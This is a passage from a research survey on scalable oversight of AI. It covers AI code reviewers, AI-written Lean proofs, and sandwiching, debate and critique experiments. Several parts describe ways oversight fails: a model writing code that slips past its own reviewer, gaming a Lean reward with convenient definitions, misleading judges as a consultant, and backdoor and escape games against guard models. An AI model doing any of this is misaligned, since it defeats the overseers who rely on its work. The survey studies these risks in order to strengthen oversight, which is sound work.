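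At OpenAI, authors often made their changes with help from Codex, so in some of the 52.7%, Codex may have acted on a comment by Codex while a person did little more than approve the result.

*CodeReviewBench* (2026) defends developers' responses as a measure of whether review comments are useful. Comments have no equivalent of a program's tests, and responses are available from millions of repositories. A company could fake them only by changing the behavior of real developers on a large scale. These are reasonable grounds for using responses to compare products, but responses are less suitable for judging oversight, because a wrong comment that persuades the code's author counts as a success.

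Developers in the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied adopted 56.5% of code suggestions by people but only 16.6% of those by AI reviewers. The difference was almost as large for suggestions about defects, at 53.7% against 16.7%. In the CriticGPT trial, by contrast, the model found more bugs than paid reviewers did. That trial measured whether a critic found a known bug, while adoption also depends on whether the proposed fix suits the project and whether the author trusts the reviewer. The trial's human reviewers were also contractors, who lack some of the knowledge that people working on a project have.

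The 16.6% is not comparable with OpenAI's 52.7% either, because OpenAI counted any code change that addressed the comment. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion only if the author changed the code to be closer to the suggested code and the project kept the change.

### When the same model writes and reviews the code

Trębacz and colleagues also tested how much computation the reviewer needs. They collected problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, then varied how much computation GPT-5.1-Codex could use to look for them. It still found a large share of the serious problems when given a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. Extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. They concluded that checking code can take less computation than writing it, although this does not settle whether evaluation is easier than generation in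 principle.

The reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems in code written by Codex than in human-written code, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. A company that cut its review budget would therefore lose more recall on AI-written code, which is the kind growing fastest.

Like the natural bugs in the CriticGPT trial, these known problems leave out whatever earlier reviewers missed, and the test cannot show whether a new finding is real. It may therefore understate what a larger budget adds and overstate the share of all bugs the reviewer finds.

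The same underlying model writes and reviews code in Codex. Trębacz and colleagues expect it to improve at both tasks in parallel, which should keep the reviewer from falling far behind. But a misunderstanding that leads the model to write a bug could also lead it to approve the bug. The researchers also warn that the model could learn to write code that gets past its own checks.

They reply that the reviewer has so far remained "similarly effective" on human-written and Codex-written code. They judged this by how often it raised problems that pull request authors acted on. They acknowledged that they had no clean direct measurement and that the two groups of pull requests differ.

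The 46% and 53% figures are consistent with this reply, but they are weak evidence about hidden bugs because both are shares of the comments the reviewer made. If Codex wrote a bug that its reviewer could not detect, the reviewer would not comment on it, and neither percentage would fall.

Later repairs are a better measure because they can reveal bugs that the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues reported that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes, but they gave no figure and did not separate Codex's code from human code. They also had no control group, so the decline could partly reflect better coding models.

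Reviewing a model's code with the same model is now common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, in which 47% said their organizations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

### Over-reliance on clean reviews

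Trębacz and colleagues called over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a review that raises no objections as a guarantee that the code is safe. Trębacz said in the talk that OpenAI was already starting to see people rely on the reviewer this way, although missed problems were not yet common.

The more faulty changes pass review, the less a clean review should reassure anyone. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's original tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Each model reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort, and could run its own tests. The models accepted 65% to 78% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% to 51% at high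 effort.

False alarms were much rarer. Across all models and effort settings, there were 495 reviews of wrong changes and 315 reviews of correct ones. The models accepted the change in 290 of the first group (59%) and 288 of the second (91%). By the researchers' count, about 17% of the agent-written Django changes that pass the original tests are wrong. With the pooled acceptance rates, the chance that a change is wrong after a clean review is

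(0.17 × 0.59) / (0.17 × 0.59 + 0.83 × 0.91) ≈ 0.12

A clean review would lower the chance of a fault from about 17% to 12%, which is useful but doesn't guarantee that the change is correct. The true effect may be larger, because the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, so a reviewer could reasonably have accepted them. Shen and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that makes an AI review tool, still concluded that no setting was a strong safeguard.

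Other reviewers miss even more. In *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a test built from real bugs in open-source projects, the strongest systems found about a third of the known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

Many changes nevertheless get little visible human review. The tracking site Amplifying counted about 2.1 million pull requests by Codex between August 31 and October 25, 2026. Projects merged 85.8% of them, with a median wait of eight minutes. In company-owned projects and others with at least ten stars (a rough sign of popularity on GitHub), 28.6% of merged pull requests had a recorded review by a person other than the author.

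*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, of the agent-written pull requests that received a review, 57.6% were reviewed only by agents and 8.1% only by people. These records probably understate human oversight, since a maintainer can read a change without commenting, and some changes are too small to need much review.

If the only person involved merges whatever the AI reviewer approves, the AI reviewer has in effect become the overseer. Some companies also let an AI reviewer block changes on its own. At the internet company Cloudflare, one that enforces engineering standards blocked 16,000 merges in four months, according to Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*.

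## Results beyond most experts that can still be checked

Engineers can usually check an AI code reviewer's comments, given enough time. In 2026, AI systems also produced results that most or all experts in a field had been unable to produce, and people could still confirm many of them. These cases are relevant to the gap step, the claim that oversight still works when the system under review is more capable than its judge.

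### The permanent and the determinant

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a matrix, a table of numbers. For a matrix with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In a larger matrix, each product takes one number from every row and every column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest.

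A 20 × 20 matrix has about 2.4 quintillion such products, but a well-known shortcut gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, which complexity theorists write as VP ≠ VNP. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes the conjecture as a simpler variant of P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

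As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof gives a lower limit on the work involved. For some positive constant c, computing the permanent of a large n × n matrix takes at least

2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

additions and multiplications. A method counts as efficient if it needs at most n^k steps for some fixed k, and n^k is the same as 2^(k log n), with logarithms to base 2. As n grows, (log n)^(4/3) outgrows every fixed multiple of log n, so no efficient method exists.

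Anthropic's 70-page paper comes with about 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). No human mathematician had checked the proof when it was released, according to the project's own page. A day later, Aaronson (2026) nevertheless wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Lean certified both companies' proofs well beyond what a journal would normally demand. Specialists had failed to settle the conjecture for 47 years, but a specialist could accept the answer before anyone had checked the proof by hand.

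### What Lean verifies

To use Lean, someone defines the objects, states a theorem about them and writes a proof, all in a formal language. Lean's core program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and results it has already checked. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* points out that Lean needs even the obvious steps that a proof for human readers skips. Including these steps makes formal proofs very long.

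A small example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number. If a = 2j and b = 2k, then a + b = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k), which is again twice a whole number. Lean would require a justification even for rewriting 2j + 2k as 2(j + k).

But suppose the writer carelessly defines an even number as one that equals some whole number. Every whole number is now "even", and Lean still accepts the theorem because it follows from that definition. Lean cannot check whether the definition matches what the writer meant.

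A person therefore has to read the definitions and the statement of the theorem, but can leave the proof to the kernel. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the formal proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic's models produced in November has 17.4 million lines. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about 200 days.

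The same division of labor explains why the capability gap did so little harm here. A more capable author can write a longer and stranger proof without adding to what a person must read, and a persuasive style does not help a wrong step get past the kernel.

### Whether the theorem is the intended one

Reading a theorem's statement is easier than reading its proof, but people can still get it wrong. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, says the main worry is that Lean might be verifying a different theorem from the one intended. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built six small misleading files to show how this can happen. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one calls 1 a prime number. Automated tools caught three of the tricks, including a hidden extra axiom. The other three relied on misleading definitions and passed every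 automated check, including one by a second, independent kernel, so only someone who read the definitions would notice them.

Those were toy examples, but milder mismatches have occurred in real cases. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long it must take to solve a certain kind of logic puzzle. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow notes that OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its written paper, but still considers the hypothesis refuted. Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that AI models had compared its Lean proof with the printed one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). No proof-checking kernel can make that comparison, because it requires judging meaning, and the models that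 made it were copies of the ones that wrote the proof.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that the Lean version of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written version. If the formal statement is right, the theorem still holds despite such a mismatch, but readers may learn a faulty argument for it. The paper accepts that it can be useful to know only that Lean has verified a result, but argues that mathematicians want the ideas in a proof, and few will look for them in millions of lines of code.

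The kernel can also have bugs, and one in 2026 made Lean's checks unsound (Xena, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, concludes that Lean code is important evidence but that AI-written code needs some further tests first, and that in many cases nobody has yet run them systematically. These tests matter more when developers train a model by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts its file, because the model can then earn the reward by using convenient definitions, which the kernel will accept.

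### Physics answers that corrected the answer key

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists who had already solved them, so answers could be checked against known solutions. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less without AI. One problem took a published calculation about a five-dimensional spacetime and asked for the corresponding number in four dimensions. A physicist who had worked on the original calculation needed about a day to solve it, and two of the weaker models got it wrong because they used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

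The researchers asked for numerical answers that a model could not easily guess, so that a program could mark them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and calculation tools, got 49 of the 50 questions right at an average cost of under $3 per question. Without the web it got 46. Each model attempted the set only once under each condition, so small differences in score mean little.

At first, Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. When the researchers went back to the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all of Astra's answers to those problems turned out to be right.

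The human answers were meant to be the ground truth, but several were wrong. A developer who had used the original answer key as a training reward would have penalized the model for correct answers. The errors were found because the model and the key gave different numerical answers, and someone could recheck the calculation to see why. This method misses any problem where the expert and the model made the same mistake, since nobody has a reason to recheck answers that match.

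Some of the ambiguity came from two questions that left a convention unspecified. More than one number was defensible for each, so the researchers changed the marking to allow for this. An unclear question, like a careless definition in Lean, can lead to a wrong verdict even when the calculation is correct.

TheoPhysEval is weaker evidence about the capability gap than VP ≠ VNP, because people had already solved every problem in it. It mostly shows a gap in breadth. Chandra and colleagues doubted that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set, but dozens of specialists together could supply the full answer key. An overseer can pool specialists' knowledge in the same way wherever the work divides into parts that someone understands.

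The researchers also chose problems with verifiable answers, and found these harder to construct in some areas of physics than in others. They stress that a concrete calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and asked a good question about it. In their experience, current agents were poor at choosing which problems were worth solving. Choosing problems is much closer to a fuzzy task, and a numerical answer key would not help anyone judge it.

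### Security flaws found and fixed

A report of a security flaw can include a test, such as an input that crashes the program. The program's maintainers can try that input even if they would never have found the flaw themselves.

After confirming that a flaw exists, a maintainer still has to decide how serious it is, write a fix and check that the fix breaks nothing else. If reports arrive faster than maintainers can do this, a critic that finds more flaws adds little security in the short run. The order in which maintainers handle the findings then matters a great deal, and ranking them by importance takes more judgement than confirming that a program crashes.

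Formal proofs could take over some of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found long-hidden bugs. Such proofs used to take experts years. But each one covers only the property that somebody thought to state, so a proof that a tax program never reads memory it shouldn't does not show that it calculates the right tax.

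### Proofs without a mechanical check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers that together solved 372 major open problems. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Xena estimates that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

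The papers without Lean code are the closest of these cases to what scalable oversight is meant to handle, because people have to judge a more capable author's argument by reading it. Three retractions show that such an argument can be wrong, but we can't tell from them how many errors readers have yet to find. The successes with Lean don't help us estimate that number either, because the kernel checked the proofs and people did not have to be good judges of them. A critic that helps a person judge a prose argument has a harder task, since no kernel will correct the person's verdict.

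The papers were hard to read. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years on the unique games conjecture, one of the problems that OpenAI's model solved. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help and had to ask Astra to piece together basic claims from all over it. Because that proof had a Lean version, its readers were trying to understand it more than to find errors. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* discusses the proof of a theorem that had remained open since Yuen's own partial result in 2016. Yuen presumed the proof correct because it had a Lean version, but expected to need time to digest it.

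Long before AI wrote proofs, mathematicians relied on proofs they did not fully understand. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on some famous ones and trusted the authors and other readers. But a human author normally understands the proof and can answer questions about it, while an AI-written proof may at first have no person who understands it. People can sometimes catch up quickly. Within days of the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, two researchers had posted simpler proofs. OpenAI also recruited three theorists, including the two who had proposed the hypothesis, to verify and study its version.

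Aaronson's introduction to Braverman's *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) invites theoretical computer scientists to answer a survey on how FOCS, one of the field's two leading conferences, should change now that AI is superhuman at proving theorems. A conference could, for example, require authors to explain their work in person or on video, so that they do some of the work of understanding a result before asking reviewers to spend time on it. But this rule would be a poor test of correctness, because someone can clearly explain a proof that contains a sign error.

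## Experiments in which a weaker judge oversees a stronger model

When an AI-written proof hasn't been formalized in Lean, readers have to decide for themselves whether to believe it. Researchers would like to know how often people decide correctly when the AI is more capable than any expert, but they can't measure this directly because nobody could check the decisions. Instead, they study a smaller gap in ability. They choose questions that experts can answer, then have a person or model that can't answer them alone decide with help from an AI.

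### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and that of experts. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They illustrate the design with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model has absorbed a great deal of medical research, along with outdated and debunked material, and people without medical training try to get only sound advice from it. They can question it, compare its answers or retrain it, but they can't ask a doctor or consult the medical literature. Doctors assess the advice only once the non-experts are satisfied with it, and the researchers then improve the method and try again. The researchers want a method that works on the first attempt, because an overseer of a superhuman system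 would have no experts to ask.

The experiment itself was simpler. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions at levels from high school to professional. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The model received the whole story, but participants had only five minutes, too little time to read it.

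| Share of questions answered correctly | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with an unreliable assistant did better than the people or the assistant did alone, but worse than experts. They were also overconfident. When the combined vote on an MMLU question reached the highest possible confidence, the answer was wrong 19% of the time.

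The team listed several reasons for caution about these results. It started with five people on each of the two tasks and dropped the top scorer from each, because both had outscored the model without help. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, which an overseer of a superhuman system would not.

Even if the non-experts had matched the experts, that would show only that the method can close a gap of that size on that kind of question. The design can't test performance above the experts' level, and its answer key counts any mistake the experts share as correct. A failure would be more informative, since a method that can't close a small gap is unlikely to close a large one, unless stronger assistants also give much better help.

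### Knowing, deferring and checking

The participants may have beaten the model without evaluating anything it told them. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the MMLU data and found that people were less likely to be right when they talked with the model for more than one turn. They suggest that some of the gain came from participants answering the questions they knew and otherwise going with the model.

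A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. MMLU questions have four options, so a person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest scores

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 57%

which is what participants scored alone. If the person copies the model instead of guessing, and the model is right 57% of the time on those questions, the score becomes

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75%

which is what they scored with the model. The close match is partly luck, since the model probably did worse on questions that people found hard. But the example shows that a team can beat both of its members even if neither can tell when the other is wrong. As Recchia and colleagues point out, this advantage shrinks as models improve, because fewer questions remain that the person can answer and the model can't.

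The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, about five points below the real score. Participants there checked the model by asking it to quote the passage that contained the answer, then searching the story for the quotation.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own, in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct. In one, 192 people answered questions that required specialized knowledge, with help from a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of them right. Before the conversation, half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This improved their accuracy when the model's own answer was wrong, but gave no advantage overall.

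In the other experiment, people read long answers by GPT-4 and researched the claims online. One group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check its answer. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for existing beliefs, would explain this. The result is a problem for any oversight method that relies on people looking things up after reading the model's answer.

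A shared critique can influence readers in a similar way. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique of it. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are close (5.25 and 5.75), but the new ratings vary much less. With only four people, we can't tell whether the critique informed or anchored them. If it anchored them, adding raters would help less than usual, because their mistakes would no longer cancel out.

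### Debates about a text the judge has not read

Debate is an older proposal for helping a weak judge. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks one. Each side gains by exposing the other's false claims, so the judge may only need to follow the dispute. Theoretical results support this idea, although one known problem is that some arguments are too tangled to refute. The experiments tested debate in a simpler way.

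*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as stand-ins for future models. The debaters, mostly students from New York University's debate team, read a science-fiction story from QuALITY and argued about a question on it in front of a judge who had not read it. They could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questioned a single expert who had to defend an assigned answer that was wrong half the time.

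Judges could end the session whenever they liked. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who is 90% sure of the correct answer after two extra rounds scores about −0.25. One who is 90% sure of the wrong answer scores about −3.4, so confident mistakes are very costly.

Judges chose correctly in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence from the consultant, whereas a debate opponent would have had every reason to supply it.

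When GPT-4 took the experts' place, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, not a meaningful difference. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Debate was therefore more accurate, and consultancy less accurate, with the more skilled human experts, though this comparison is between people and one early model.

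Khan, Hughes and colleagues then got good results with models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges who had not read the story were right 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. Model judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same three conditions.

The researchers also made the experts more persuasive, for instance by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one another model predicted the judge would like best. Greater persuasiveness made judges more accurate when the experts were debaters, but less accurate when they were consultants, who argue without an opponent. Choosing arguments by predicted approval is a mild form of training on approval, so these results give some early evidence about the pressure step.

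*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The figures above overstate the danger because real consultants are not wrong half the time, but the person still hears only one side.

Judges who answer questions about a story they haven't read start without an opinion, which is rare on public questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19, on which they already held beliefs. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Among judges with mainstream beliefs, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

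Khan and colleagues warn that their result depends on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge could not tell. They also note that their debaters' only advantage was access to the text. The judge could have answered many of the questions by reading it.

### Judges who lack skill

A superhuman system's advantage over its overseer will go beyond having read things the overseer has not. It may also be better at mathematics or at reasoning in general, and showing the overseer a quotation can't make up for that.

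*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested gaps in both information and ability between judge and debaters. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and weaker models such as Gemma 7B and GPT-3.5 judged. In three of the nine tasks, only the debaters could see the article being debated. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge and debaters saw the same material.

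Debate beat consultancy on every task. This is a weak test, because a consultant who must defend a wrong answer half the time can leave a judge worse off than having no help. A better comparison is with the judge's unaided answers. Debate clearly helped when the judge lacked the article, though not as much as giving the judge the article. It gave a small advantage or none when the judge lacked skill.

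The difference makes sense. One genuine quotation may settle whether a character in a story was at home. But a judge may see a step in a proof, a correct objection to it and a false defense of it, and still not know whether the step is valid.

Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use models. The judge then found the consultant equally convincing whether the chosen answer was right or wrong. A developer who trained the consultant on these verdicts would reinforce its mistakes. With an opponent present, the judge accepted correct answers slightly less often but was much better at rejecting wrong ones.

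The team remained optimistic about debate, partly because developers train models to answer questions rather than to judge arguments. Stronger debaters also made judges somewhat more accurate, so better debating may partly make up for a growing gap in ability between judge and debater.

### When a single critique helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, from May 2026, again examined the case where nothing is hidden from the judge, but with newer models. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems came from programming competitions and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that involve working out the rule that turns one colored grid into another.

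The study scored judges with macro-F1, because plain accuracy can flatter a judge who approves everything. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", one calculates

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and then averages the two. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them is 70% accurate. The F1 for "correct" is 0.82, but the F1 for "incorrect" is zero, so the macro-F1 is only 0.41.

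| Problems | Strong model | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in the judge's macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
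| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |

The changes are measured against a judge who saw only the strong model's solution and its defense. In the three successful pairs, the critic helped mainly by keeping the judge from approving wrong solutions. Approving a wrong solution is the more harmful error in training because it rewards the model for bad work.

Pairs succeeded only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking 82% of the time when it heard only from the solver, but 31% of the time when it also heard from a critic. With a critic, it mostly summarized what the two sides had said. The two conditions are a plausible hypothesis, because there were only five pairs. The first Qwen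 result also fell to +7.3 points when the researchers used a simpler prompt for the judge.

A single critique gave the whole benefit, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. This supports the CriticGPT trial's simple design, in which people read one critique and no reply to it.

Gemini 3 Flash became a much better judge of a model that solved five puzzles in eight, even though it could solve only one in eight itself. The puzzles come with worked examples, so a judge can test a proposed rule against the examples without being able to discover the rule. The gap between the models was therefore much smaller in checking than in solving, and the gap in checking is the one that matters for oversight.

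The successful judges also scored within three points of the critic. This is good if the critic is good, but it means the judges missed what the critic missed. As with Codex, the same model did the work and criticized it.

### Critiques from a weaker model

The critic can also be the weaker model. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, from June 2026, a much smaller model criticized a strong model's answer to a question, and the strong model then revised it. The critic could suggest that the strong model had missed a condition or should check a special case, and did not have to know the answer or say exactly what was wrong.

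The strong model produced up to 16 final answers per question, and a question counted as solved if any of them was correct. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, weak critiques raised the share solved within 16 answers from 84% to 90%. With one answer, the share rose only from 50.5% to 52%. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the share solved with one answer rose from 62% to 72%.

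Some of this improvement may come from the chance to revise, regardless of the critique's content. The comparison did not include a strong model that revised its answer without a critique. On IFEval, the model did better even with the critiques that the researchers picked as the worst than with no critique (68% against 62%).

Misleading critiques lowered the strong model's score on the science questions. The researchers selected critiques after which a correct answer had become wrong, and reused them on other answers to the same question. With four answers allowed, the strong model then solved 68% of the questions, compared with 75% when it received no critique. If a bad critique can mislead a reader more capable than the critic, it would probably mislead a less capable reader even more.

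The researchers then trained strong models to answer as if they had received a helpful critique. They kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer matched the known answer. On held-out science questions, average accuracy rose from 38% to a peak of 43%, then fell to 39% by the end of training.

These results show that a weak critic can help a strong model do better work. They provide less evidence about oversight, because no judge weaker than the model had to decide whether the work was acceptable. Counting questions with at least one correct answer among 16 is also a generous measure for oversight, because an overseer without the answer key would still have to identify the correct answer.

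### How success changes as the gap grows

Most of these studies tested only one or two gaps in ability between the judge and the model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to describe how oversight changes across the full range of gaps. They had models of different strengths play four games in which an opponent, called the Houdini, tries to get past an overseer, called the Guard. They measured general ability by Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. A 400-point lead means voters would prefer the stronger model about 91% of the time.

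For each game, the team fitted one line that related a model's skill as a Guard to its general ability, and another for its skill as a Houdini. It then used these lines to estimate how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini 400 points stronger:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among a group of players by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
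| Backdoor Code | Spot a program altered to fail on one chosen input | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The four percentages are not directly comparable, because a judge who flips a coin would get 50% in debate, while random play almost never wins the other games. Debate's higher score is therefore not enough to show that it is the best method. The estimates fall further as the opponent gets stronger, except in debate, where they level off at about 50%.

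The estimates already allow for a chain of intermediate Guards, as in recursive reward modelling. The whole chain works only if every step does, so

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and loses that advantage point for point as the Houdini gets stronger. Against a Houdini 400 points stronger, the Guard wins 50% of the time. If the Guard instead oversees a model halfway between them, which then oversees the stronger model, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 58% of the time. With four smaller steps, each succeeds 85% of the time but the chain only 52%. Intermediate steps can therefore help, but adding too many lowers the chance of success. If the game favors the Houdini at equal ability, a single step is generally best.

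In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, general ability improved Guards more than Houdinis, so a chain of ever better overseers gains an advantage over the models it oversees. In Backdoor Code, general ability improved Houdinis more. More capable Houdinis won more often there because more of their backdoors worked, although they did not hide them any better.

These percentages are extrapolations from early-2025 models and fairly artificial games. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and assumed that the lines stay straight and that the steps are independent. In Wargames, another model decided whether the AI had escaped. The figures show how much the success rate depends on the task, even at the same gap in general ability, but they should not serve as estimates for real oversight.

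### Harder tests with errors that experts have marked

A judge, like a critic of code, can reject a faulty answer for the wrong reason. This matters when the gap in ability between judge and model is larger, because a judge who relies on superficial signs of error may do well until a more capable model makes errors without those signs.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long answers in which experts marked and explained the mistakes. The five datasets cover medicine, science, mathematics, programming and a mixed set with questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Researchers can use them to score the verdict and the explanation separately.

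GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the flaw. The hardest cases were arguments about code that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. The best model identified the mistake in 40% of them and human experts in 26%, though the experts' low score may also reflect disagreement among them about what the mistake was.

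Researchers can also use the datasets to repeat sandwiching on harder material, with models in two of the three roles. A weak model judges, a stronger but imperfect one answers, and the experts' notes serve as the ground truth. This works only while the notes are better than the model's own judgement, and on some of the data their advantage is already small. On Lojban, the best model named 87% of the flaws, the same share as a human expert. On the medical answers, it named 80%, while a single clinician named 34%.

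The medical answer key was still usable because, like the one for TheoPhysEval, it pooled the work of several experts. Pooling lets researchers test somewhat wider gaps between judge and model than they have so far.

But in all of these studies, the researchers got the correct answers from experts, a program or the rules of a game. The results make it likely that help can raise a weaker judge's accuracy when the judge can check the claims that decide the question. They give little reason to expect the same when the judge can't check those claims, and none of the studies tests a system that is more capable than everyone who could supply the correct answers.

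## Experiments on transfer to tasks without labels

The transfer step is hard to test directly because it concerns tasks where nobody can confirm an error. Some researchers have run a critic on ordinary answers and asked people to judge its criticisms. Others have hidden the correct labels during training and used them only to score the result.

### An audit of answers rated "flawless"

CriticGPT learned from code, but McAleese and colleagues also tried it on a large part of ChatGPT's training data, most of which was not code. They took answers that a first rater had called "flawless" and had a version of CriticGPT without the search step criticize them. This version makes fewer claims, but a larger share of them are true. Whenever it described a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor reported that the critique had found a problem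 that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

The result suggests that the critic found real problems outside code, but it doesn't show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding them. The 6% is a share of all the answers that a second person rated, while the 24% is a share of only the answers the critic had flagged. Out of 1,000 "flawless" answers, raters without critiques would mark down about 60. If the critic flags 200 and reviewers mark down 24% of those, they catch 48, which is fewer. If it flags 500, they catch 120. Even in the first case, the critic would save work, since people would review 200 answers instead of 1,000.

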